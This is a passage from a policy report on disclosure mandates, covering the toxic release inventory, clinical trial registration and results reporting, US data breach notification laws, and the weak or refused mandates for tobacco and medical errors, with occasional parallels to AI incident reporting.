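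*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day their emissions figures were published later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry. Managers may have been responding to shareholders, but it is also possible that the companies with the most surprising figures had paid the least attention to waste and so had the cheapest cuts still to make. The paper describes its result only as consistent with pressure from financial markets.

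Investors presumably cared because pollution could bring lawsuits, clean-up costs and new regulation. The people exposed to the chemicals seem to have had less direct influence. The economist Sanders notes that earlier research found no sign that the inventory's data changed households' behaviour, but he found that the new data released when the inventory expanded led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution.

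Much of the law's effect depended on organisations that made the data readable. Factories had been reporting the same data for a decade when the advocacy group Environmental Defense opened Scorecard in April 1998. The website, which cost about $450,000 to set up, let visitors enter a postcode, see what each local factory released, and send a ready-written fax to the company's president. Graham and Miller report that almost immediately the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members that they would have to cut releases further.

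### How much did pollution fall?

Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, and officials came to describe the inventory as one of the country's most successful environmental measures. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, credited it with large voluntary cuts beyond what the law required. Releases fell by 37 percent in the first five years but by only 10 percent in the next five. EPA officials thought companies had made the cheap changes first, and that economic growth in the 1990s then made further cuts harder.

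Nobody had collected comparable national figures before 1987, so there is no earlier trend to compare with the decline. Nor was there a comparison group of similar American factories that reported their releases confidentially. The decline followed the mandate, but parts of it appear to have had causes other than embarrassing publicity. Releases to the air fell by 61 percent while the Clean Air Act of 1990 was bringing in new controls on toxic emissions. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the total reduction in discharges to rivers and other surface water. One had closed, another was running below capacity because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under an agreement with the EPA.

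However, the inventory may have reduced pollution partly by leading Congress to regulate, since the shock of the first figures helped build support for the 1990 act. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a later law review article, reaches the related conclusion that disclosure programmes in general show the most promise when they work through legal mechanisms.

Some of the reduction came from changes in reporting, not from producing less waste. A study cited by Graham and Miller found that such changes accounted for half of the reductions in waste that companies reported between 1991 and 1994. A factory might, for example, reclassify recycling as "in-process recovery", which it did not have to report. Changes in method could also raise the reported figures. When the pulp and paper industry adopted a new method of estimation for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

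The 46 percent figure leaves out chemicals and industries that the EPA added or removed after 1988, so changes in the official list cannot explain it. But leaving them out also hides substitution. If a factory replaced a listed solvent with an unlisted one, its reported releases fell even if the new solvent was just as harmful. Graham and Miller note that the law created an incentive for such substitutions, and that executives who wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters favoured simple ones because they worked quickly.

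Those lists ranked companies by the weight of the chemicals they released, and a pound of a mildly toxic chemical counted as much as a pound of a potent one. Companies therefore had no particular reason to start with the most dangerous releases. Even so, releases of known or suspected carcinogens fell by 16 percent between 1995 and 1999, while releases of other chemicals fell by 7 percent. Among these carcinogens, releases of dichloromethane fell by 40 percent, but releases of styrene rose by 26 percent and those of formaldehyde by 22 percent.

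Recycling and treatment also kept chemicals out of the environment without reducing the waste that factories produced. Total waste rose by 5 percent between 1991 and 1999, but manufacturing output grew by 48 percent, so factories were producing less waste per unit of output. The evidence supports a real improvement, and the mandate very probably contributed to it, but the evidence does not support crediting the mandate with the whole 46 percent.

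### Expansion and attempted cutbacks

For its first decade the inventory left out metal mines, the largest source of the releases it was meant to count. Mines began to report in 1998, along with power stations and several other industries. In 1999, 108 mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, mostly metals left on land, while about 20,700 manufacturing sites reported 2.3 billion. The EPA had also added nearly 300 chemicals in 1995, roughly doubling the list. The 1986 law let it add both chemicals and industries by regulation, without a new act of Congress. Industry blocked repeated proposals to make companies report the chemicals they used, objecting to the paperwork and the risk to trade secrets.

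In 2006 the administration of George W. Bush proposed to excuse nearly 4,000 companies from detailed reports and suggested collecting data only every other year, but the inventory has remained annual. A total of 21,669 sites reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases for 2023, and EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases have fallen 21 percent since 2014. Water Online's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency On PFAS Pollution* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the agency added another of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS to the inventory's list, with the first reports due in July 2027.

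## Clinical trial results and the US law of 2007

Drug companies knew what their trials had found, whereas many chemical companies had never added up their own emissions before 1987. The US government also knew the trial results, because a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a new drug approved. But the public lacked information that the FDA had, and doctors relied mainly on medical journals, where companies could publish some trials and leave out others.

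### Selective publication

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, often by comparing it with a placebo. Suppose a drug works only slightly, so that each trial has an even chance of detecting the benefit. A company that runs eight trials can expect about four successes. If it publishes only those four, doctors see no failed trials, even though every article may be accurate. The published results also overstate the benefit, because trials are more likely to succeed when chance has favoured the drug. A developer that runs many tests on an AI model can choose which results to publish in the same way.

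In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues measured the problem for 12 antidepressants. They took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, with more than 12,000 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles. The counts in the table come from *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of similar cases across medicine.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
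|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 94 percent appeared positive. The FDA had reviewed all the trials, including the unpublished ones, and judged 51 percent positive. The drugs' average benefit also looked 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance, but they usually measure several others. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to Turner's 74, describes how articles made negative trials look positive. Some omitted unfavourable outcomes, and others presented a secondary outcome as the main one. The counts alone don't show why so many negative trials stayed unpublished. Journals may have rejected some of them, but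 the harm to doctors and patients is the same. *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials*, by Zarin, Ide and colleagues, adds that hiding results wrongs the volunteers, who agree to take part on the understanding that the trial will inform medical knowledge.

Unraveling stalled here as it does in Dye's model, because doctors did not know which trials had taken place. If companies must list every trial in a public registry before it starts, anyone can see which results are missing.

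### The first duty and the events of 2004

Calls to end selective publication grew over almost 40 years, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report trials. Congress took a first step in 1997 by requiring registration of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases, but it did not require reporting of the results. The government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In *Beyond Trial Registration*, Sim and Detmer (2005) noted that compliance with registration laws had been incomplete.

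In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for fraud over its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. The state accused the company of suppressing trial results that showed an increase in suicidal thoughts among children. GlaxoSmithKline settled the same year for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials online. Other drug companies set up their own trial registries.

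In September 2004, three years before the US law, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. If a trial began enrolling patients on or after 1 July 2005, its sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) had to register it before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. *The ICMJE and URM* explains that the registry had to be free for anyone to search and run by a not-for-profit body, which ruled out companies' own registries, and that only ClinicalTrials.gov qualified in 2004. According to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, the editors also warned that they would treat entries with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate.

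At the end of the same month Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug increased the risk of heart disease. Sim and Detmer report that critics accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding results that showed this risk in drugs of the same type. The withdrawal came too late to have prompted the journals' rule, but it added to the case for a law.

### What the journals achieved

Bhatt (2008) recalls in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers at first resisted the rule because they feared that registration would be burdensome and would stifle competition. Many complied anyway, and between 20 May and 11 October 2005 the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73 percent, from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. Ganguli reports in *A Question of Quality* that registrations by universities surged the most before the deadline.

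The rule worked because a company that wanted to be able to publish a success had to register the trial before enrolling anyone, when it did not yet know the outcome. If the trial then failed, the entry was already public. The editors needed no inspectors or courts, since they could ask each author for a registration number.

Some of the increase came from a backlog of trials already under way, which all had to meet the September deadline. Japan's main registry had a similar peak around that time. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that after the peak, new registrations there fell below 40 a month and stayed at that level for about two and a half years.

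Editors also did not apply the rule consistently. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 percent of the trials published in ten leading journals were unregistered. In a broader sample of published trials, 39 percent appeared to be unregistered. Even perfect enforcement would have left a large gap. By refusing articles about unregistered trials, editors could achieve much of what a duty to register trials would, but they could not make companies report results.

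### The duty to report results

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which Congress passed in September 2007, requires the sponsor of a covered clinical trial to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor must also submit a summary of the results to the site within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the final measurement of the trial's main outcome. The sponsor can apply for a delay if the FDA has not yet approved the product. A sponsor that breaks the law can be fined more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

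The act covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people, and small feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that by July 2024 the registry held more than 500,000 studies, most of them not covered by the act. Foreign research is often not covered either. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 thirty British universities had 1,468 completed trials on the registry without results, only four of which were subject to the act.

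For years it was unclear exactly which trials the act covered. The government did not publish detailed regulations until late 2016, and they took effect in January 2017, more than nine years after the act passed. In February 2020 a federal court ruled that the duty also applied to trials from the years before the regulations.

### How many sponsors comply

Two early studies found very low compliance, but both probably understated it because they included some trials that the law did not cover. A 2012 study found results for 22 percent of the trials it examined. A 2015 study found that sponsors had reported results for 13 percent within a year and 38 percent at any time.

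The 2017 regulations made a better test of compliance possible. For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and used the official criteria to identify 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9 percent of these trials, and on time or late for 63.8 percent. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time share, at 31.4 percent.

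The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. Experience mattered even more, as the odds of reporting at all were about 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) describes a similar divide between the private and public sectors in France, where a European regulation also requires results within a year. Of the trials completed there in 2021, 69 percent in the private sector had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21 percent in the public sector.

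These patterns suggest that many missing results are due to neglect. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), an article on a law blog, attributes most failures to missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Academic researchers also gain little from writing up a treatment that failed. But in 2026 Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to remain unreported if a company had sponsored them. Deliberate concealment could explain that finding, but so could companies shutting down or abandoning the product.

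A result missing from the registry may still be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that reached primary completion between 2014 and 2017, not all of them covered by the law. Of these, 46 percent had results in the registry and 69 percent had a journal article. Articles are a poor substitute for registry results when the concern is selective reporting, because authors have more freedom over what to include.

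The share of missing results has probably fallen since 2019, when it was 36 percent. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely covered by the law had no results in the registry. An independent tracker put the figure at 21.5 percent. The three figures come from different methods, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Did the medical literature improve?

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals reported 7 of the 15 negative trials as negative (47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs). The published results exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations,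 compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

That is a clear improvement, though the sample is small and the law explains only part of it. Several of the trials took place before 2007, and the journals' rule was introduced between the older drugs and the newer ones. The remaining failures are consistent with the case for registration. Of the eight negative trials that journals did not report accurately, five tested the same drug, vilazodone. All five were unpublished, and Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of them.

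### A law without fines

If a sponsor does not report its results, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice" inviting it to correct the problem. If the sponsor does not, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and after another 30 days it can impose a fine. Between 2013 and April 2026 it sent 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices, and The Center Square, a news service, reported that none had led to a fine. The first formal notice listed on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page is from April 2021, more than 13 years after the act. At $10,000 a day for each trial, fines for the 1,523 unreported trials that DeVito and colleagues counted would have come to about $15 million a day.

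The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored a formal notice (FDA, 2024). The agency had sent fewer than 250 in total over 13 years. The law is hard to enforce partly because officials have to search the files of each trial to establish whether the law covers it, as TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* explains. The campaign group considers the law badly written for this reason.

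DeVito and colleagues thought that poor compliance was probably due to the lack of enforcement. Yet the duty had some effect even without fines, since companies and universities both reported far more results as the one-year deadline approached. Large, experienced sponsors usually have staff to handle regulatory paperwork, and many of them complied. The law had much less effect on sponsors who had no such staff, or who had a reason to withhold results and could see that nobody paid a fine.

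Universities rushed to register trials in 2005, when failing to do so meant losing the chance to publish, which matters a great deal to an academic career. They were slower to report results, for which the penalty was a large fine that the government never imposed. A modest penalty that sponsors expected to face seems to have worked better than a severe one they did not expect, although registering a trial is also less work than reporting its results.

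On 30 March 2026 the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED, which had recommended this approach, expected it to prompt the reporting of hundreds of missing results, since similar reminders had worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

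## Data breaches and the notification laws that began in California

Outsiders cannot spot an undisclosed data breach the way they can spot missing results in a trial registry, because there is no list of expected breaches. A thief who copies a company's customer files leaves the originals in place, so customers notice nothing until someone opens a credit card in their name. Even then, they seldom know which of the many organisations holding their details lost them. A company that stays silent keeps its customers, avoids lawsuits and saves the cost of notifying them, while its customers go without a warning that might have helped them protect themselves. Unraveling does not start because, as Dye explained, a silent company may have nothing to disclose.

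In a 2002 survey of computer security staff, mostly at large corporations and government agencies, 90 percent had detected a breach in the past year, but only 34 percent said they had reported intrusions to the police. In the previous year's survey, those who had not reported intrusions feared bad publicity and thought competitors would exploit the news. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents American mutual funds, cited these figures in a letter to a California senator. The institute wanted companies to remain free not to disclose breaches, and argued that publicity could alert a hacker whom the police were investigating.

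Before California's law took effect, federal laws set security standards for medical and driving records but did not require anyone to report a breach, as *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan 2009) explains. People usually found out only after somebody had misused their data. Some breaches still became public, and *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* (Skinner) lists several from early 2003. Hackers stole the records of 55,000 students and staff at the University of Texas, and a data processor in Nebraska reported the theft of eight million credit card numbers.

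### The payroll breach and the California law

In February 2002 Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of California's lower house, was preparing a bill to make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than two days before the deadline for new bills, he asked two lawyers whether he should add anything, as he later recalled in *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2009). Deirdre Mulligan, of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested requiring that people be told when an intruder had gained access to their data. The other, Chris Kelly, expected fierce opposition but thought the clause would at least give Simitian something to trade away. The bill passed the lower house with 41 votes, the minimum needed.

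On 5 April hackers got into a state database that held the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 members of the legislature. The state discovered the breach on 7 May and told the employees on 21 May. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Identity Theft Precautions for California State Employees* (2002), officials were fairly sure that the hackers had not removed any data. However, a senate committee heard that someone in Germany had since tried to get into one worker's bank accounts.

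Steve Peace, who chaired the senate's privacy committee, held a hearing in June and decided to propose his own law. He and Simitian agreed to promote identical bills, one in each house, to double their chances. Simitian put his version into an abandoned bill about digital signatures. He thought the legislators' own experience helped immeasurably. Covering state agencies also helped the bills, because Republicans who might have resisted a new burden on business were happy to criticise the state bureaucracy. As with the disclosure of toxic releases after Bhopal, the proposal existed before the event that won it enough votes. The governor signed Peace's bill, SB 1386, in September 2002, less than six months after the breach.

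The Investment Company Institute had lobbied hard against California's law. One of its members had 15 million shareholders, and sending them all a single notice would cost about $5 million in postage. The Institute also argued that a company could escape the duty to notify by never checking for intruders, so the law would penalise companies that took security seriously. The drug maker in Dranove and Jin's example cuts back its studies of side effects because it has the same incentive to avoid finding problems.

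The final law was narrower than the version the institute criticised, which covered any data that an unauthorised person "may have" accessed. As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) applies when an unauthorised person has acquired the data, or the company reasonably believes one has, and it excludes employees who obtain data in good faith for work. If individual notices would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the company can use email, its website and the main news media instead. But the duty to notify still begins only once the company knows of a breach, so the law did not resolve the objection about companies that never look for one.

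From 1 July 2003 the law applied to state agencies and to any business operating in California that held computerised personal data. It covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or an account number and the code needed to use it. A business had to notify affected residents of a breach without unreasonable delay, unless the police needed more time. Encrypted data was exempt, which gave companies a reason to encrypt. Injured customers could sue for damages, but the law set no fines.

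The law also did not require companies to tell any state official about a breach, so California had no count of breaches. According to Senator Joe Simitian's *SB 24*, between 2008 and 2010 Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed three versions of Simitian's bill to change this, and a new governor signed the fourth. Since January 2012, a company has had to send the attorney general a copy of the notice if a breach affects more than 500 Californians. Santa Clara County (2011) reported a survey in which 28 percent of recipients did not understand the possible consequences of the breach after reading the notice.

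### ChoicePoint and the other states

The mutual fund institute had warned that California would export its policy to states that had not chosen it. It was right about the law's reach. As InformationWeek pointed out, most midsize and large American companies were likely to have customers in California.

ChoicePoint, a data broker with about 19 billion records, disclosed in February 2005 that it had sold the personal details of some 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. California law required it to notify the Californians among them. People in other states could read in the news that their details might also have been sold and that ChoicePoint had no duty to tell them. After heavy publicity, ChoicePoint wrote to people in other states too.

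LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon disclosed breaches of their own. By the end of October the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had counted 80 breaches in eight months, involving more than 50 million people. The count includes only breaches that became public, and disclosures may have risen much faster than breaches themselves.

California's law required companies to notify only Californians, but ChoicePoint's records covered the whole country, so its letters to Californians were also evidence about people in other states. This made the gaps in the law unusually easy to see. New Jersey's chemical reports, by contrast, had revealed nothing about factories in Ohio. Other states began to copy California's law, and by June 2009 Regan counted 44 that had one. The last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018.

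The laws that other states copied from California were not identical. New York, for example, also required companies to notify three state offices, and to notify the national credit bureaus if a breach affected more than 5,000 residents. Companies with customers across the country had to follow all these rules.

### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Supporters expected that people who received a notice would watch their accounts or block new credit, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid having to send notices. The effect on companies matters more if most recipients do nothing. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes it as making companies bear more of the true cost of a breach, which otherwise falls on other people.

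States adopted their laws in different years, so researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. It compared the change in each state after it adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had none. The study found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2 percent.

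Even a perfect notification law could not have prevented most identity theft, because breaches caused at most 35 percent of the known cases. The comparison may also understate the laws' effect, because a letter can prompt someone to discover and report a theft that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and companies such as ChoicePoint sent letters to people in states without a law. But states worried about identity theft may have passed other measures at about the same time, which could account for some of the improvement.

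An average over all states also hides differences between their laws. Kesari objects in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that scholars have treated these laws as if they only informed consumers. Some laws also require companies to notify regulators, some let victims sue, and some excuse a company from giving notice if it judges harm unlikely. A state that lets companies decide whether a breach is harmful enough to report has a weaker mandate than one where the attorney general sees every large case. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, a 2024 paper on whether the laws change companies' behaviour, still calls their effectiveness "far from settled".

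### Why Congress did not pass one law

After the ChoicePoint breach, members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills on breach notification in 2005 and 2006. Incidents had often led to privacy laws before. Congress protected video rental records in 1988 after a Washington newspaper published a list of the tapes that a Supreme Court nominee had rented. This time Congress had a large scandal, a working model in California and support from much of the industry. In May 2005 the Business Software Alliance called for a federal law to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and banks soon made such a law a top priority. Banks also objected to paying to replace customers' cards after retailers lost the numbers.

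The main obstacle to a federal law was disagreement over whether it should preempt, or displace, the state laws. Preemption would simplify compliance for companies, whereas a federal minimum would only add another rule. But if the federal law was weaker than California's, preemption would reduce protection for Californians. Consumer groups could accept preemption in the 1990 nutrition labelling act because most foods had no compulsory label before then. Supporters of breach disclosure already had much of what they wanted, and they gained more each year as further states passed laws. That probably made them less willing to compromise, while companies wanted a federal law more as the state rules multiplied. The same dispute has since arisen over AI bills.

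Regan also describes disagreement over what the notices were for, whether they worked and which breaches should count. Agreement was harder because breaches affect every industry and eight congressional committees had some authority over the subject. In 2006 two House committees each replaced the text of the other's bill with its own, and an attempt to reconcile the versions failed. Members introduced bills again in 2007 and 2009, but Congress has never passed a general notification law.

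Congress did pass narrower notification requirements. After a breach at the Department of Veterans Affairs compromised the records of 26.5 million veterans, Congress required the department to adopt rules for notifying veterans. In 2009 it used an economic stimulus act to make hospitals and other health organisations notify patients of breaches, and also notify the health department and the news media if a breach affected more than 500 people. The act left stricter state laws in place. Health organisations were already subject to federal privacy rules, so keeping those state laws did not deprive them of a uniform standard they might otherwise have had.

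### Reports to investors and to the government

Two later federal mandates cover attacks on companies more broadly, and neither is mainly for the people whose data was lost. The SEC adopted the first in 2023. A listed company must publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. It must decide without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can authorise a postponement, typically for national security or public safety, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. Companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks.

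A breach that is disastrous for customers but costs the company little may not be material, and the SEC's incident rule does not apply to most private companies. Still, the rule seems to have made reports faster and easier to compare, according to *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a similar rule for AI incidents. In April 2026 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind or narrow the rule, arguing that the annual report it requires gives one risk more weight than any other (freewritings.law).

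Congress passed the other mandate, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, in March 2022. The government had relied on companies to report attacks voluntarily. Two incidents had exposed the weakness of that arrangement, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Hackers had used updates from the software company SolarWinds to enter government networks, and a ransomware attack had shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They would report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), not to the public, much as developers report serious AI incidents to a state office under California's later AI law.

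None of this binds companies until CISA issues a final rule. It proposed one in April 2024 that would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less paperwork and closer alignment with other federal rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and a lapse in its parent department's funding then delayed further meetings with industry. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. More than four and a half years after the act, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

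## Tobacco, medical errors and climate risk, where mandates were weak, refused or withdrawn

Lawmakers eventually required disclosure of company accounts, toxic releases, drug trials and data breaches, and each time a scandal or disaster helped. These successes alone cannot show that scandals produce mandates, because they leave out any scandals that led to nothing. Suppose that five mandates each followed a scandal. A scandal would be an excellent predictor of a mandate if those were the only five scandals, but a poor one if there were fifty and the other forty-five led to nothing.

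Disclosure mandates for tobacco, medical errors and climate risk were weak, refused or withdrawn. These cases can show that a condition that looks decisive in the successful cases is not enough on its own. Like the successful cases, they can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they were chosen for their outcome.

### Tobacco

By the late 1950s, cigarette makers had good reason to believe that their product caused lung cancer. Large British and American studies had linked smoking to the disease in 1950. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. Three scientists from the British industry toured American companies and laboratories in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In public, the companies denied this.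 In January 1954 they bought space in more than 400 newspapers for "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which promised to pay for research and said, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

Smokers bear most of the harm themselves, so unraveling was more likely to work for cigarettes than for factory emissions, and for a few years it partly did. In the late 1950s, filter cigarette makers competed to advertise low tar and nicotine. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which distrusted the measurements, persuaded them to drop such claims in 1960 and allowed the claims again only in 1966. No company published what it knew about cancer. None had a safe cigarette to sell, so publishing would have driven smokers away from its own brands as well as its rivals'.

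In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Within months the FTC adopted a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Before the rule took effect, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and none in advertisements. The Act barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. It also barred states from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes.

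The label cost the companies almost nothing, removed the threat of stricter rules and helped them argue in court that smokers had known the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a later version of the act blocked claims that cigarette advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, although smokers could still sue for fraud.

The label was also a weak disclosure mandate because it required companies to print the government's conclusion but not to disclose any information of their own. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that nicotine was addictive. The public learned of the memo only in 1994, after a paralegal copied thousands of pages of the company's files. Minnesota sued the industry that year for consumer fraud and antitrust violations, and its lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages. The state's settlement in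 May 1998 opened those documents to the public. In November a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to post them online. California's expert report on frontier AI later cited this history as a precedent.

Ingredient disclosure took longer still. From the mid-1980s, companies had to give the federal health department a list of what they added to tobacco, but the list left out which company or brand used each additive, and the department had to keep it confidential. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand. The companies sued, and in 2002 a federal appeals court struck the law down because it would have destroyed the value of their trade secrets without compensation. The federal Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 required companies to give the FDA a list of ingredients by brand and quantity, but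 it still protects trade secrets from publication.

In 1964, tobacco regulation had much of what preceded other mandates: strong evidence of harm, an authoritative official report, wide publicity, and a regulator with a rule ready. Congress was the obstacle. Members from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions there, and the industry could accept a weak national rule in exchange for freedom from stronger ones. Also, no one had yet shown that the companies were hiding what they knew. Hearings had exposed concealment before the 1933 securities act was passed, but those about tobacco, along with the leaks, came thirty years after the warning label.

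The mandate came only with the 2009 act, 15 years after the leak, and the largest cigarette maker supported it. The FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, and a broad tobacco bill had failed in the Senate in 1998. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA the authority it claimed.

### Medical errors

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients in the United States each year. Even the lower figure exceeded the annual number of road deaths.

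The higher figure came from a study of New York hospitals in 1984. Medical care had injured 3.7 percent of the patients, 13.6 percent of those injuries ended in death, and reviewers attributed 58 percent of the injuries to error. Applied to the 33.6 million hospital admissions in the country in 1997, these rates give

33.6 million × 0.037 × 0.136 × 0.58 ≈ 98,000.

The calculation assumes that New York was typical and that errors caused the same share of fatal injuries as of all injuries. It also depends on reviewers' opinions of what better care would have achieved. Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested such opinions in 2001 by having doctors review 111 deaths in veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 6 percent of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable. But they thought only 0.5 percent of the patients would, with the best care, have lived three months or more in good cognitive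 health. The true toll is therefore very uncertain, though the headlines used the higher numbers.

The institute wanted two reporting systems. The first would require hospitals to tell their state about errors that killed or seriously harmed a patient, and the public would have access to some of this information. The second would collect voluntary, confidential reports of lesser errors and near misses. President Clinton endorsed mandatory reporting in February 2000, but the main associations of hospitals and doctors opposed it.

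Opponents of mandatory public reporting argued that it would discourage hospital staff from reporting errors honestly. Usually only the staff involved know that they nearly gave the wrong drug. If their report could end up in a newspaper or a malpractice suit, they would keep quiet, and the hospital would lose the chance to fix whatever caused the mistake.

Aviation supplied the model. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly survived. Their airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports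 an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has received well over a million reports.

This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must report accidents to a federal investigator, which publishes its findings. Aviation thus combines confidential reporting of near misses with mandatory reporting of accidents and public findings, much as the institute had proposed for hospitals. Opponents of mandatory reporting adopted only the confidential part of this model.

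Congress also made reporting of medical errors voluntary in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, which passed the House by 428 votes to 3 in July 2005. Hospitals may send information about errors to expert bodies called patient safety organisations, and lawyers generally cannot obtain that information for use in a lawsuit. Patients who sue can still obtain their medical records.

Some evidence supports the fear of publicity. Joel Weissman and colleagues surveyed hospital leaders in six states and reported in 2005 that 69 percent thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting errors even inside the hospital, though those leaders had an interest in the answer. Surgeons' behaviour is better evidence than these opinions. When New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, some surgeons seem to have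 avoided the sickest patients, although this was a response to published scores rather than to a duty to report individual errors.

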